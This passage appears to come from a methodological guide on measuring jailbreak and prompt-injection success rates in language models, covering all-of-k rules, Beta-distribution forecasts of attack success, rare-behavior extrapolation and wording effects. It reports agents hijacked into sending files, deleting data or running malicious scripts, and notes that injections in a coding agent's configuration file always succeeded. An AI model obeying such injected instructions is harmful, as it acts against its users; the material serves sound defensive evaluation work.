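If a tester uses ten new responses and the judge makes no mistakes, a prompt with failure probability p meets the all-of-10 rule with probability p¹⁰. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one that requires at least five failures in ten.

| p | Chance that all 10 fail | Chance that at least 5 of 10 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% |
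| 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 80% | 11% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A prompt that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so it will usually fail the rule. To have an even chance of passing, a prompt needs a success rate of 93%, and for a 95% chance it needs 99.5%. Monteuuis and colleagues point out in an appendix that as k grows, the all-of-k rate approaches the share of prompts that succeed every time. A model could have a rate of zero under this rule while giving harmful answers to most requests.

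The all-of-10 rule also gives the same verdict to a prompt that produced nine harmful answers out of ten and a prompt that the model refused ten times. Nine out of ten is strong evidence of a stable failure, because it puts p above about 61% with 95% confidence.

A single verdict per prompt does not systematically exaggerate the average rate at which the judge flags responses, although Monteuuis and colleagues recommend using more than five to get an "unbiased" success rate. Their requirement of ten successes instead measures how often the judge flags a response every time. This removes random false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flags a response 10% of the time will almost never do so ten times in a row. It does not remove false alarms that the judge repeats every time, and it discards real failures that the judge occasionally fails to flag.

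The all-of-k rule makes more sense in its original setting. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it originated in τ-bench, a test of AI agents, as a measure of whether an agent completes a task in all k trials. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of that benchmark's office tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 17.60% every time. A company that needs the work done correctly each time should care about the lower figure.

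Requiring success on every attempt is the cautious choice when success is what the user wants. In red-teaming, success means that the model did something harmful, so the same requirement makes the model look safer. The equally cautious rule there is any-of-k, which counts a prompt as successful if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

An advantage of all-of-k is that a tester can stop at the first harmless response, which takes about two generations on average for a prompt with p = 50%. The test is a reasonable way to pick the most dependable attacks from a long list, but a poor way to decide which failures to dismiss.

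### Reporting a rate for each prompt

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each attack and averaged the results. They used GPT-4o at temperature 1 to write 384 different attacks, run the simulated application being attacked, and judge each response once. They sent each attack to the application 50 times, with no chat history and a random seed each time, for a total of 19,200 attempts.

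The researchers call an attack's expected success rate its "discoverability". The name is a little misleading, because the rate measures how often a known prompt works, not how likely an attacker is to think of it. Most of the attacks had rates near zero, but some succeeded much more often. The average over all 384 attacks estimates the ordinary single-attempt success rate, so a tester who measures each attack separately still gets that figure and also learns which attacks account for the successes.

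An attack that succeeded in 40 of the 50 attempts would have an estimated success rate of 80%. A tester who required ten successes in ten attempts would discard an attack with that rate 89% of the time. To test whether the rates contain extra information, Freenor and colleagues used them to improve the program that wrote the attacks. The rates improved it more than single-attempt results did, but measuring them required 50 times as many responses, and the comparison doesn't show whether trying 19,200 different attacks once each would have worked as well.

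Freenor and colleagues chose 50 repetitions mainly to save computing, and report that further attempts barely changed the estimates. That is only limited support for stopping at 50, because after 50 attempts one more result can move the average by at most two percentage points, whether or not the average is accurate. For an attack with 25 successes in 50, the Wilson interval still runs from 37% to 63%, and for an attack with none, the true success rate could be as high as 6%. Fifty attempts are enough to separate an attack that usually works from one that rarely does, but not to rank attacks with similar rates. The judge's errors also affect every measured rate, and in this study the judge was the same model as the target.

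*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used ten runs per scenario to estimate average safety scores and found that accuracy improved most between one run and five. But its smaller samples overlapped with the ten-run reference, which inflates the agreement between them, as in Larsen's study.

### When someone needs a yes or no

Sometimes a decision depends on a measured success rate. OpenAI (2026) launched a program in March that pays outside researchers to report safety problems. When a report claims that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent, the behavior must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This rule is pass-or-fail, but it does not require success every time, so a hijack that works nine times in ten would qualify.

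The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher must make, and ten would give unreliable verdicts on attacks whose success rate is near the threshold. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail to qualify in 17% of ten-attempt tests, and one that works 40% of the time would qualify in 37%. With 100 attempts, both error rates would fall to about 2% or 3%. Attacks far from the threshold need fewer attempts.

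A 50% threshold may be sensible for deciding which reports to pay for, since staff have to reproduce a problem before they can investigate it. But it would be a bad test of whether a product is safe, since an attack that works 20% of the time could still hijack about 200 of 1,000 agents. A lower threshold makes sense when one success can do great harm or when attempts take little effort, and a higher one makes sense when the harm is minor.

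Publishing the counts lets readers apply their own threshold. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each case four times and reports how many cases failed each number of times, from zero to four. It warns that even zero or four failures do not prove that a case will always have the same outcome. Four failures out of four are compatible with a failure probability as low as 47%, and four safe runs with one as high as 53%.

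## Estimating the failure rate behind a few samples

A few generations are consistent with a wide range of failure rates for a prompt, but results from other requests can narrow that range by showing how common each failure rate is. A single failure is probably a rare event that the tester happened to catch if nearly all requests fail less than 1% of the time, but probably not if a third of them fail most of the time. Mingqian Feng and colleagues use this idea in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* to predict, from about 100 attempts per request, how often an attack will succeed within 1,000 attempts. The same statistical model can estimate how often a prompt will fail, given that a tester has seen it fail once.

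### How failure rates vary between requests

Feng and colleagues assume that each request has its own fixed failure probability p, and they describe how p varies across requests with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and its height at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The average of p is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, the curve is steepest near zero, so many requests almost never fail. A large β makes high failure rates rare.

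For their simulations, the researchers used α = 0.4 and β = 4, written Beta(0.4, 4). The mean failure rate is then 9.1%, but half of the requests fail less than 3.8% of the time, 30% fail less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 2% fail more than half the time.

In the team's experiments, each attempt could use a newly generated attack prompt, so p describes a request under a particular attack rather than one exact wording. The arithmetic also works for repeating an identical prompt, but α and β should then come from identical repeats too.

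### What one failure predicts

Suppose a tester sends a prompt n times and sees k failures. To update the Beta distribution, the tester adds the failures to α and the clean generations to β, which gives Beta(α + k, β + n − k). The new estimate of p is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

In effect, Beta(0.4, 4) counts as 4.4 earlier generations with 0.4 failures among them.

| Result so far | Updated distribution | Estimate of p |
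|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(0.4, 4) | 9.1% |
| 1 failure in 1 try | Beta(1.4, 4) | 25.9% |
| 1 failure, then 2 clean tries | Beta(1.4, 6) | 18.9% |
| 1 failure, then 10 clean tries | Beta(1.4, 14) | 9.1% |
| 3 failures in 3 tries | Beta(3.4, 4) | 45.9% |
| 10 clean tries and no failure | Beta(0.4, 14) | 2.8% |

One failure nearly triples the estimate but leaves it very uncertain. The middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 2% to 66%.

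These estimates include the failure that started the investigation. A tester should leave that failure out of a simple share such as 3 in 20, but can safely include it here because the starting distribution already allows for all the requests that would have passed. The tester must also count any earlier tries of the same prompt that passed.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting distribution. For one of the team's attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted values were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, and a single failure would raise the estimated failure rate from 27% to 73%. For another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted values were α = 0.54 and β = 16.16, and a single failure would raise the estimate only from 3% to 9%. A tester therefore needs some idea of how other requests behave under the same attack before drawing strong conclusions from one failure.

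Judge errors weaken the evidence further. With a Beta(0.4, 4) prior, if the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a flagged first response has a 36% chance of being harmless. The expected failure rate after that flag is about 19%, compared with 26% if the judge made no errors.

### Why a prompt that worked once does worse on retest

If a tester sends 1,000 prompts once each, and the prompts' failure rates follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, about 91 will fail. If the tester sends those 91 again, only about 24 will fail a second time. The 91 prompts have an average failure rate of 26%, compared with 9% for the full set, but many of them failed the first time only by chance.

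Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Jordan's repeated refusal tests showed the same pattern.

The effect can make a useless fix look successful. If a developer changes something irrelevant after one failure and tries the prompt again, the new response has a 74% chance of being clean. Ten clean responses in a row would still occur 18% of the time, and 50 in a row about 3%.

### Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts

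To estimate α and β, the tester sends each request n times and counts the failures, k. If every request had the same p, the counts would follow a binomial distribution. Because p varies, they follow a beta-binomial distribution instead:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A computer searches for the α and β that maximize the joint likelihood of the counts for all requests.

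Fitting a Beta distribution directly to each request's share of failures, k/n, is simpler but treats those shares as exact. Under Beta(0.4, 4), 59% of requests will show no failures in ten generations, even though none has a failure probability p of exactly zero. The beta-binomial fit allows for this. Microsoft's *SABER*, a free software package based on the paper, does the fit and makes a prediction with a confidence interval using only the number of failures and attempts for each request.

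The next step is to predict the attack success rate under any-of-N, written ASR@N. A request with failure probability p is still unbroken after N attempts, meaning that it has produced no harmful answer, with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of unbroken requests:

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

When N is large, the second factor is very close to N^(−α). Going from n attempts to N therefore multiplies the unbroken share by about (n/N)^α, and the first factor cancels out:

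ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fit gives α = 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share, 40%, by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 15.9%. The predicted success rate is therefore about 84%.

The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a target. In this example, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts. That figure is very sensitive to α. It would be about 38,000 if α were 0.35 and 10,000 if α were 0.45. Feng and colleagues tested such predictions on three cases that were already close to 95% after 200 attempts. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

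### How accurate the predictions were

The experiment used three attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. Text augmentation randomly changed letters and capitalization. The other two attacks used trained models. ADV-LLM added text to the end of the request, and Jailbreak-R1 rewrote it. The team ran each attack against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini and scored the responses with two judges, which makes 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge.

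For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rate within 1,000 attempts. They then predicted that rate from a random 100 of the attempts, and repeated this five times. Their naive baseline treated each request's observed share of successes as its true p. The table shows results for one of the judges, HarmBench's own classifier.

| Attack | Target model | True ASR@1,000 | Naive prediction | Beta prediction |
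|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The average error over all 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual results.) The largest error was 6.05 points, for text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini with the other judge.

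The baseline is easy to beat. It gives a p of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, so it predicts that the request will never succeed. In the worked example above, it would predict 60% for any number of attempts.

Some of the small errors are also misleading because the success rate was already near 100%. For Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1 mini, the prediction was off by only 0.26 points, but it implied about ten times as many unbroken requests as there were. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous than too high when a developer is deciding whether a model is safe.

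In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested a beta-binomial fit on harmful requests from AdvBench and on mathematics and programming problems. It beat older methods, including the common one of fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales, which sometimes gave predictions above 100%. One reason is that the points on the curve all come from the same generations, so a chance result shifts many of them together, while ordinary regression treats them as independent.

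### When the weaker attack becomes the stronger one

Text augmentation had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1 mini after one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. ADV-LLM's average success rate per attempt was about 27%, but its α was only 0.16, because it worked often on some requests and almost never on many others. Text augmentation averaged about 15%, with an α of 0.37, so fewer requests were nearly immune to it. Ten times as many attempts would leave 69% of ADV-LLM's unbroken requests still unbroken, but only 43% of text augmentation's. A larger α therefore means that the share of requests broken grows faster with more attempts, although one passage in the paper has this backwards.

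For a tester with one suspicious prompt, a single success with ADV-LLM is much better evidence that the attack works reliably on that request, because ADV-LLM tends to work often on the requests where it works at all.

### More requests or more generations per request

A tester with a budget of 1,000 generations could send 1,000 requests once each or ten requests 100 times each. The table gives the standard errors for three ways of dividing that budget, assuming failure rates follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution.

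| Requests | Generations per request | Error in the average failure rate | Error for one request with p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

More requests give a better estimate of the model's overall failure rate, and more generations per request show which requests produce the failures. With only one generation per request, the tester can't estimate α and β, because the same results could come from a few requests that always fail or from many that fail occasionally.

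Fitting the Beta distribution takes a balance of the two. In a simulation with 10,000 generations, Feng and colleagues got the most precise α from about 1,000 requests with ten generations each. The choice made less difference in their tests on real data. With about 8,000 attempts, the average prediction error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 attempts each and 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 each. With 800, it was 2.98 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, compared with about 3.4 points for either fewer or more requests. (The paper labels these budgets 80,000 and 8,000, but the numbers of requests and attempts multiply to a tenth of that.)

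Some requests can be given more generations than others. Kazdan and colleagues always sample next from the request with the fewest failures so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, a request that fails 25% of the time is practically certain to fail at least once, as is one that fails 75% of the time, so the predicted result depends on the requests that rarely fail. In simulations, this method helped most when a few requests were much harder to break than the rest, but the researchers found it difficult to isolate the benefit in their real data.

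A tester investigating one suspicious prompt needs extra generations from that prompt, which are the most direct evidence of its failure rate p, and a wider set of requests, which provides the starting distribution.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who has tested only a thousand queries may also want to know whether any of a million different queries will produce a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from the tested queries with the highest failure probabilities. They call a query's failure probability its "elicitation probability", which is the same p as before, measured for each query.

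The researchers calculate p for every query in the test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of p for the worst query in a much larger set. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the relationship between the score and the logarithm of the share becomes nearly straight among the highest values.

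On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

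A few hundred sampled responses are too few to measure a p of one in a million. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes only one pass through the model. That probability is lower than p, because the model could give the same information in many other words.

They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used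 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one answer will be harmful when each query gets one response. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, as it can when someone sends one low-risk prompt many times.

A smaller test was closer to ordinary red-teaming. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest p were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. A keyword is a crude measure of harm, so this is better evidence that the extrapolation works than that the answers were dangerous.

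Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just the fixed sentence. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Using this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so a tester using a public chatbot can't apply it.

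The team used these estimates to forecast the highest p among unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. However, they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test set and the unseen set. Most unseen queries therefore had other rewordings of the same request in the test set, which makes this task easier than forecasting for new requests.

### What can make the forecasts wrong

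Under a Beta distribution, every request fails eventually, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. But some requests may never fail. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, gave no harmful answer to 82% of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests, even after 10,000 responses to each. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable requests to the statistical model, but a small sample isn't enough to estimate that share. A request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of showing no failures in 100 attempts, so it would usually look the same as an unbreakable one. In the worked example, if half of the unbroken requests could never fail and α were still 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts would fall from 84% to 72%.

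Judge errors can hide requests on which the model never fails. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests on Qwen 2.5 3B. The main judge flagged at least 90 responses to every request. A stricter judge flagged none for five requests, and for 39 requests the two judges never flagged the same response. People who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, but with 79% of the stricter judge's.

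Forecasts for many attempts depend largely on the shape of the distribution near zero, which is also hard to check. Nine of the 12 Beta fits in Feng's experiment passed a statistical test, but the test used the observed counts, which contain little information about requests that fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. Biroli tested this part of the curve by fitting models to at most 100 variations of each request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The Beta model was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for one Qwen model and nearly 2 for another. Biroli's own model, which has five parameters and makes extremely low values of p rarer, was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both.

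In that experiment, the exponent corresponding to α kept rising with the number of attempts, while the Beta formula treats it as constant. The formula would therefore underpredict success at large N, and most of Feng's errors are in that direction. The difference was small for the first few hundred attempts, so the Beta model is more trustworthy for extrapolating from 100 to 300 attempts than from 100 to 10,000.

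All these methods assume that attempts don't influence each other. An attacker who reads each refusal and improves the next prompt can raise p, which makes the forecast too low. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated harmful requests would make the forecast too high. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that switching to another kind of attack can also change how quickly success grows.

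Finally, α and β describe a particular set of requests. When Feng's team fitted its predictions to a random 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but those 80 came from the same collection. The team had also left out HarmBench's copyright requests. Copyright requests were by far the most unstable in Larsen's study, so a set with many of them could have a very different distribution.

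The same problem affects the estimate for a single suspicious prompt. If similar requests actually follow Beta(0.4, 40), with an average failure rate of 1%, the estimate after one failure should be 3.4%, not 26%. More generations reduce the effect of a wrong starting distribution. If the tester sees 50 failures in another 200 generations, the two starting distributions give estimates of 21% and 25%.

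## Whether a failure survives rewording and a new setting

A measured failure probability applies to one prompt in one setting. An attack that takes over an email assistant, for example, may not work on a banking assistant. To find out how far a failure extends, a tester has to change the wording or the setting and measure again.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, did this for attacks on an AI agent. CAISI describes the experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 and updated that December.

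### Testing an attack on new tasks

Agent hijacking is another name for prompt injection against an AI agent. CAISI tested it with AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office workspace, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one, called the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so the method is more useful today than the resulting percentages.

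The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace environment, and tested them on held-out user tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

GPTFuzzer's developers scored its best template on the same requests they had used to choose it. Testing on held-out tasks reduces this problem. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, where the agent had different tools, so they are unlikely to have exploited a quirk of a few workspace tasks.

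The jump from 11% to 81% also shows that a low score against old attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The model resisted those attacks much better than its predecessor did, but nobody had designed them for this model.

### Attacking the same scenarios 25 times

CAISI also looked separately at five injection tasks, which ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. With one attempt per scenario, the success rate averaged 57% across the five tasks. With 25 attempts per scenario, where one success was enough to count the scenario as hijacked, it averaged 80%.

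The failure probability p must have varied widely between scenarios, because about a fifth of them were never hijacked in 25 attempts. If every scenario had a 57% chance of being hijacked on each attempt, the chance of a given scenario never being hijacked would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion.

If a scenario resists all 25 attempts, the 95% upper limit on an attempt's chance of success is still about 11%, so the scenario may not be immune. If the resistant fifth of scenarios contributed almost nothing to the 57% average success rate, the others must have averaged about 71%.

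About 43% of scenarios resist one attempt and 20% resist all 25, so a scenario that has resisted once still has roughly an even chance of being hijacked in the next 24 attempts.

CAISI recommends reporting each injection task separately because the tasks differed widely in success rate and consequences. Running a malicious script succeeded often and could give an attacker control of the computer. Stealing the user's files succeeded less often, but one successful theft would do far more damage than a harmless email.

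### How much wording changes the result

Researchers first measured the effect of wording using ordinary benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, which moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by up to 56 points, but the median spread across 53 tasks was only 6.4 points, so the largest figures are not typical. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test instances in all. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

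Testing every question in every wording takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which tests only some of the combinations and estimates how scores vary across all the wordings. Its simplest version gives a difficulty value to each question and each wording, or prompt template, and predicts each result from the two values. The tester can then report the average and a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of the templates exceed.

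Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from bad scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under the traditional scoring method on a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the model judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 is probably meant.)

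Averages can be stable even when results on individual questions change. When people checked the answers to 300 of the questions, the model was either right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 for only 73% of them. This figure is more relevant than the average to a red-teamer with one suspicious request.

Studies of harmful requests have found that rewording has large effects, even when a model judges the responses. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions in different tenses. They sent every version ten times to each of 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as failed if any of the ten responses was harmful. For every model, the conditional form had the highest failure rate, 15 to 71 percentage points above that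 of the command form.

The size of the effect depends on how failures are counted. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model studied separately, the worst form added 24 points with one greedy response per request and 60 points when a failure in any of 10 responses counted.

In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) tested agents instead of chatbots. Kim wrote 52 harmful requests in Korean, each in six forms that differed in social cues such as politeness or urgency. Kim then ran each version three times on three Qwen3 models with access to simulated tools. The table shows how often the agents' actions broke the safety rules.

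| Form of request | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Claiming authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Taking responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

A tester who used only the neutral form would have found no failures in the smallest model. But wording may not explain all of the differences, because the agents also saw a label naming the form of each harmful request. In Kim's follow-up test of urgent wording, which left out the instructions to skip checks, the differences were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

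Other failures hardly depend on wording. *GitInject* (2026) tested prompt injection against a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reviewed proposed software changes. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and each paraphrase ran once in the agent's configuration file and once in the description of the proposed change. Every paraphrase succeeded in the configuration file and failed in the description. For each attack, ten successes out of ten put the average success rate over paraphrases of this kind above 74% with 95% confidence. The location of the text decided the outcome, which a tester who only reworded the attack would have missed.

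Few jailbreak studies check whether a failure survives rewording or a new setting. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed papers that report attack success rates and found that only about 5% statistically tested whether those rates changed with the prompt's wording.

### Writing the variants

A prompt variant has to make the same request as the original. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends holding the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method constant. In red-teaming, the amount of detail requested should also stay the same. A request for a general explanation is easier to answer harmlessly than a request for instructions, so a different result would be weak evidence that the wording mattered.

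Before a reworded prompt is used in a test, someone should check that it keeps the original meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to compare 100 altered questions of each type on each benchmark with the originals. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also checked 35 of each. Overall, 99.8% of the checked questions kept all the information needed to answer them. Harmful requests may be harder to reword without changing their meaning, because a model asked to paraphrase one may refuse or soften it.

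A set of variants should also include several kinds of change. *PatchBench* (2026) starts from one jailbreak that worked and generates 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with changed punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. Using only paraphrases could make a model look more consistent than it is. In Romanou and colleagues' tests on ordinary questions, the worst of the word-level changes, which include typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a model may use more standard language than people do, which makes them easier for another model to handle.

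The tester should finish the list of variants before seeing any results and keep every variant on it. Rewriting a prompt until the model fails is a good way to find an attack, but the wording that worked is little evidence of how often the model fails on that request. Choosing the worst wording after seeing the results causes the same problem. Suppose the model fails 30% of the time on each of eight wordings, and the tester tries each one ten times. There is a 73% chance that at least one wording will produce five or more failures and look like a weak spot. The tester should therefore run the worst wording again and estimate its failure rate from the new results only.

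The set also needs harmless requests as a control. *PatchBench* adds ten to each set. Five keep the structure of the original request but replace the harmful goal, and five use the same alarming words in a harmless context. If the judge flags answers to these, the judge may be at fault.

Testing harmless requests as a control also helps explain why a rewording works. When Klerings and colleagues wrote requests as commands, Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests and 25 of 100 harmless ones. When they used the conditional form, it refused 76 harmful requests and 8 harmless ones. Refusals fell for both kinds of request, which suggests that the model was reacting partly to grammar. They also found that commands were heavily overrepresented in the safety training data of several open models. Adding more varied sentences to the training data cut the worst failure rate from 85% to 8%.

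One harmless control may not be enough, because refusals of harmless requests also depend on wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) clusters harmless paraphrases to find cases where a model accepts one and refuses another with almost the same meaning.

### More wordings or more repeats

Suppose a tester uses m variants, repeats each one r times, and wants the average failure rate over all wordings of that kind. The variance of the estimate has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' formula for responses and verdicts:

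(variance between wordings)/m + (variance within wordings)/(m × r)

The variance between wordings measures how much p differs from one wording to another. The variance within wordings is the average of p(1 − p) and comes from the randomness of each response. Messing gives a longer version of the formula that also covers the choice of test questions, judges and temperatures.

The two variances add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average failure rate. If ρ (rho) is the share of this total that lies between wordings, the formula becomes

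[p̄(1 − p̄) / (m × r)] × [1 + (r − 1) × ρ]

The first part is the variance for m × r independent trials. The second is the design effect, the factor by which shared wordings multiply that variance. If ρ is 0, every wording fails equally often, and repeating a wording is as informative as trying a new one. If ρ is 1, each wording either always fails or never does, so repeating it adds no information.

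With ten variants, five repeats of each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 generations carry as much information as about 17 independent trials. With 50 variants and one repeat of each, the design effect is 1, and the 50 generations count as 50 independent trials. The table shows other ways to divide 50 generations, with the standard error for an average failure rate of 30%.

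| Variants | Repeats of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 2 | 33 points |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 | 15 points |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 11 points |
| 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 33 | 8 points |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 6 points |

However many times each variant is repeated, m variants provide no more information than m/ρ independent trials. For ten variants with a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 20 trials.

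A tester can estimate ρ from a small pilot that repeats each wording at least twice. Let p̂ᵥ be the observed failure rate for wording v and p̄ the average of these rates. First calculate

B = r × Σ(p̂ᵥ − p̄)² / (m − 1)

W = r × Σ p̂ᵥ(1 − p̂ᵥ) / (m × (r − 1))

The estimate of ρ is then (B − W) / (B + (r − 1) × W). Suppose ten wordings, run five times each, produce 5, 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 failures. Then B is 0.989, W is 0.04 and ρ is about 0.83. These 50 generations give about as much information as 12 independent trials, so the tester should use the rest of the budget on new wordings.

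Messing tested the same principle on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan with the same budget that added new questions first and then new wordings. Wording had little effect on MMLU accuracy, which ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions. Messing therefore recommends a pilot to find out where the variation lies before running the full test.

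### When repeats are still needed

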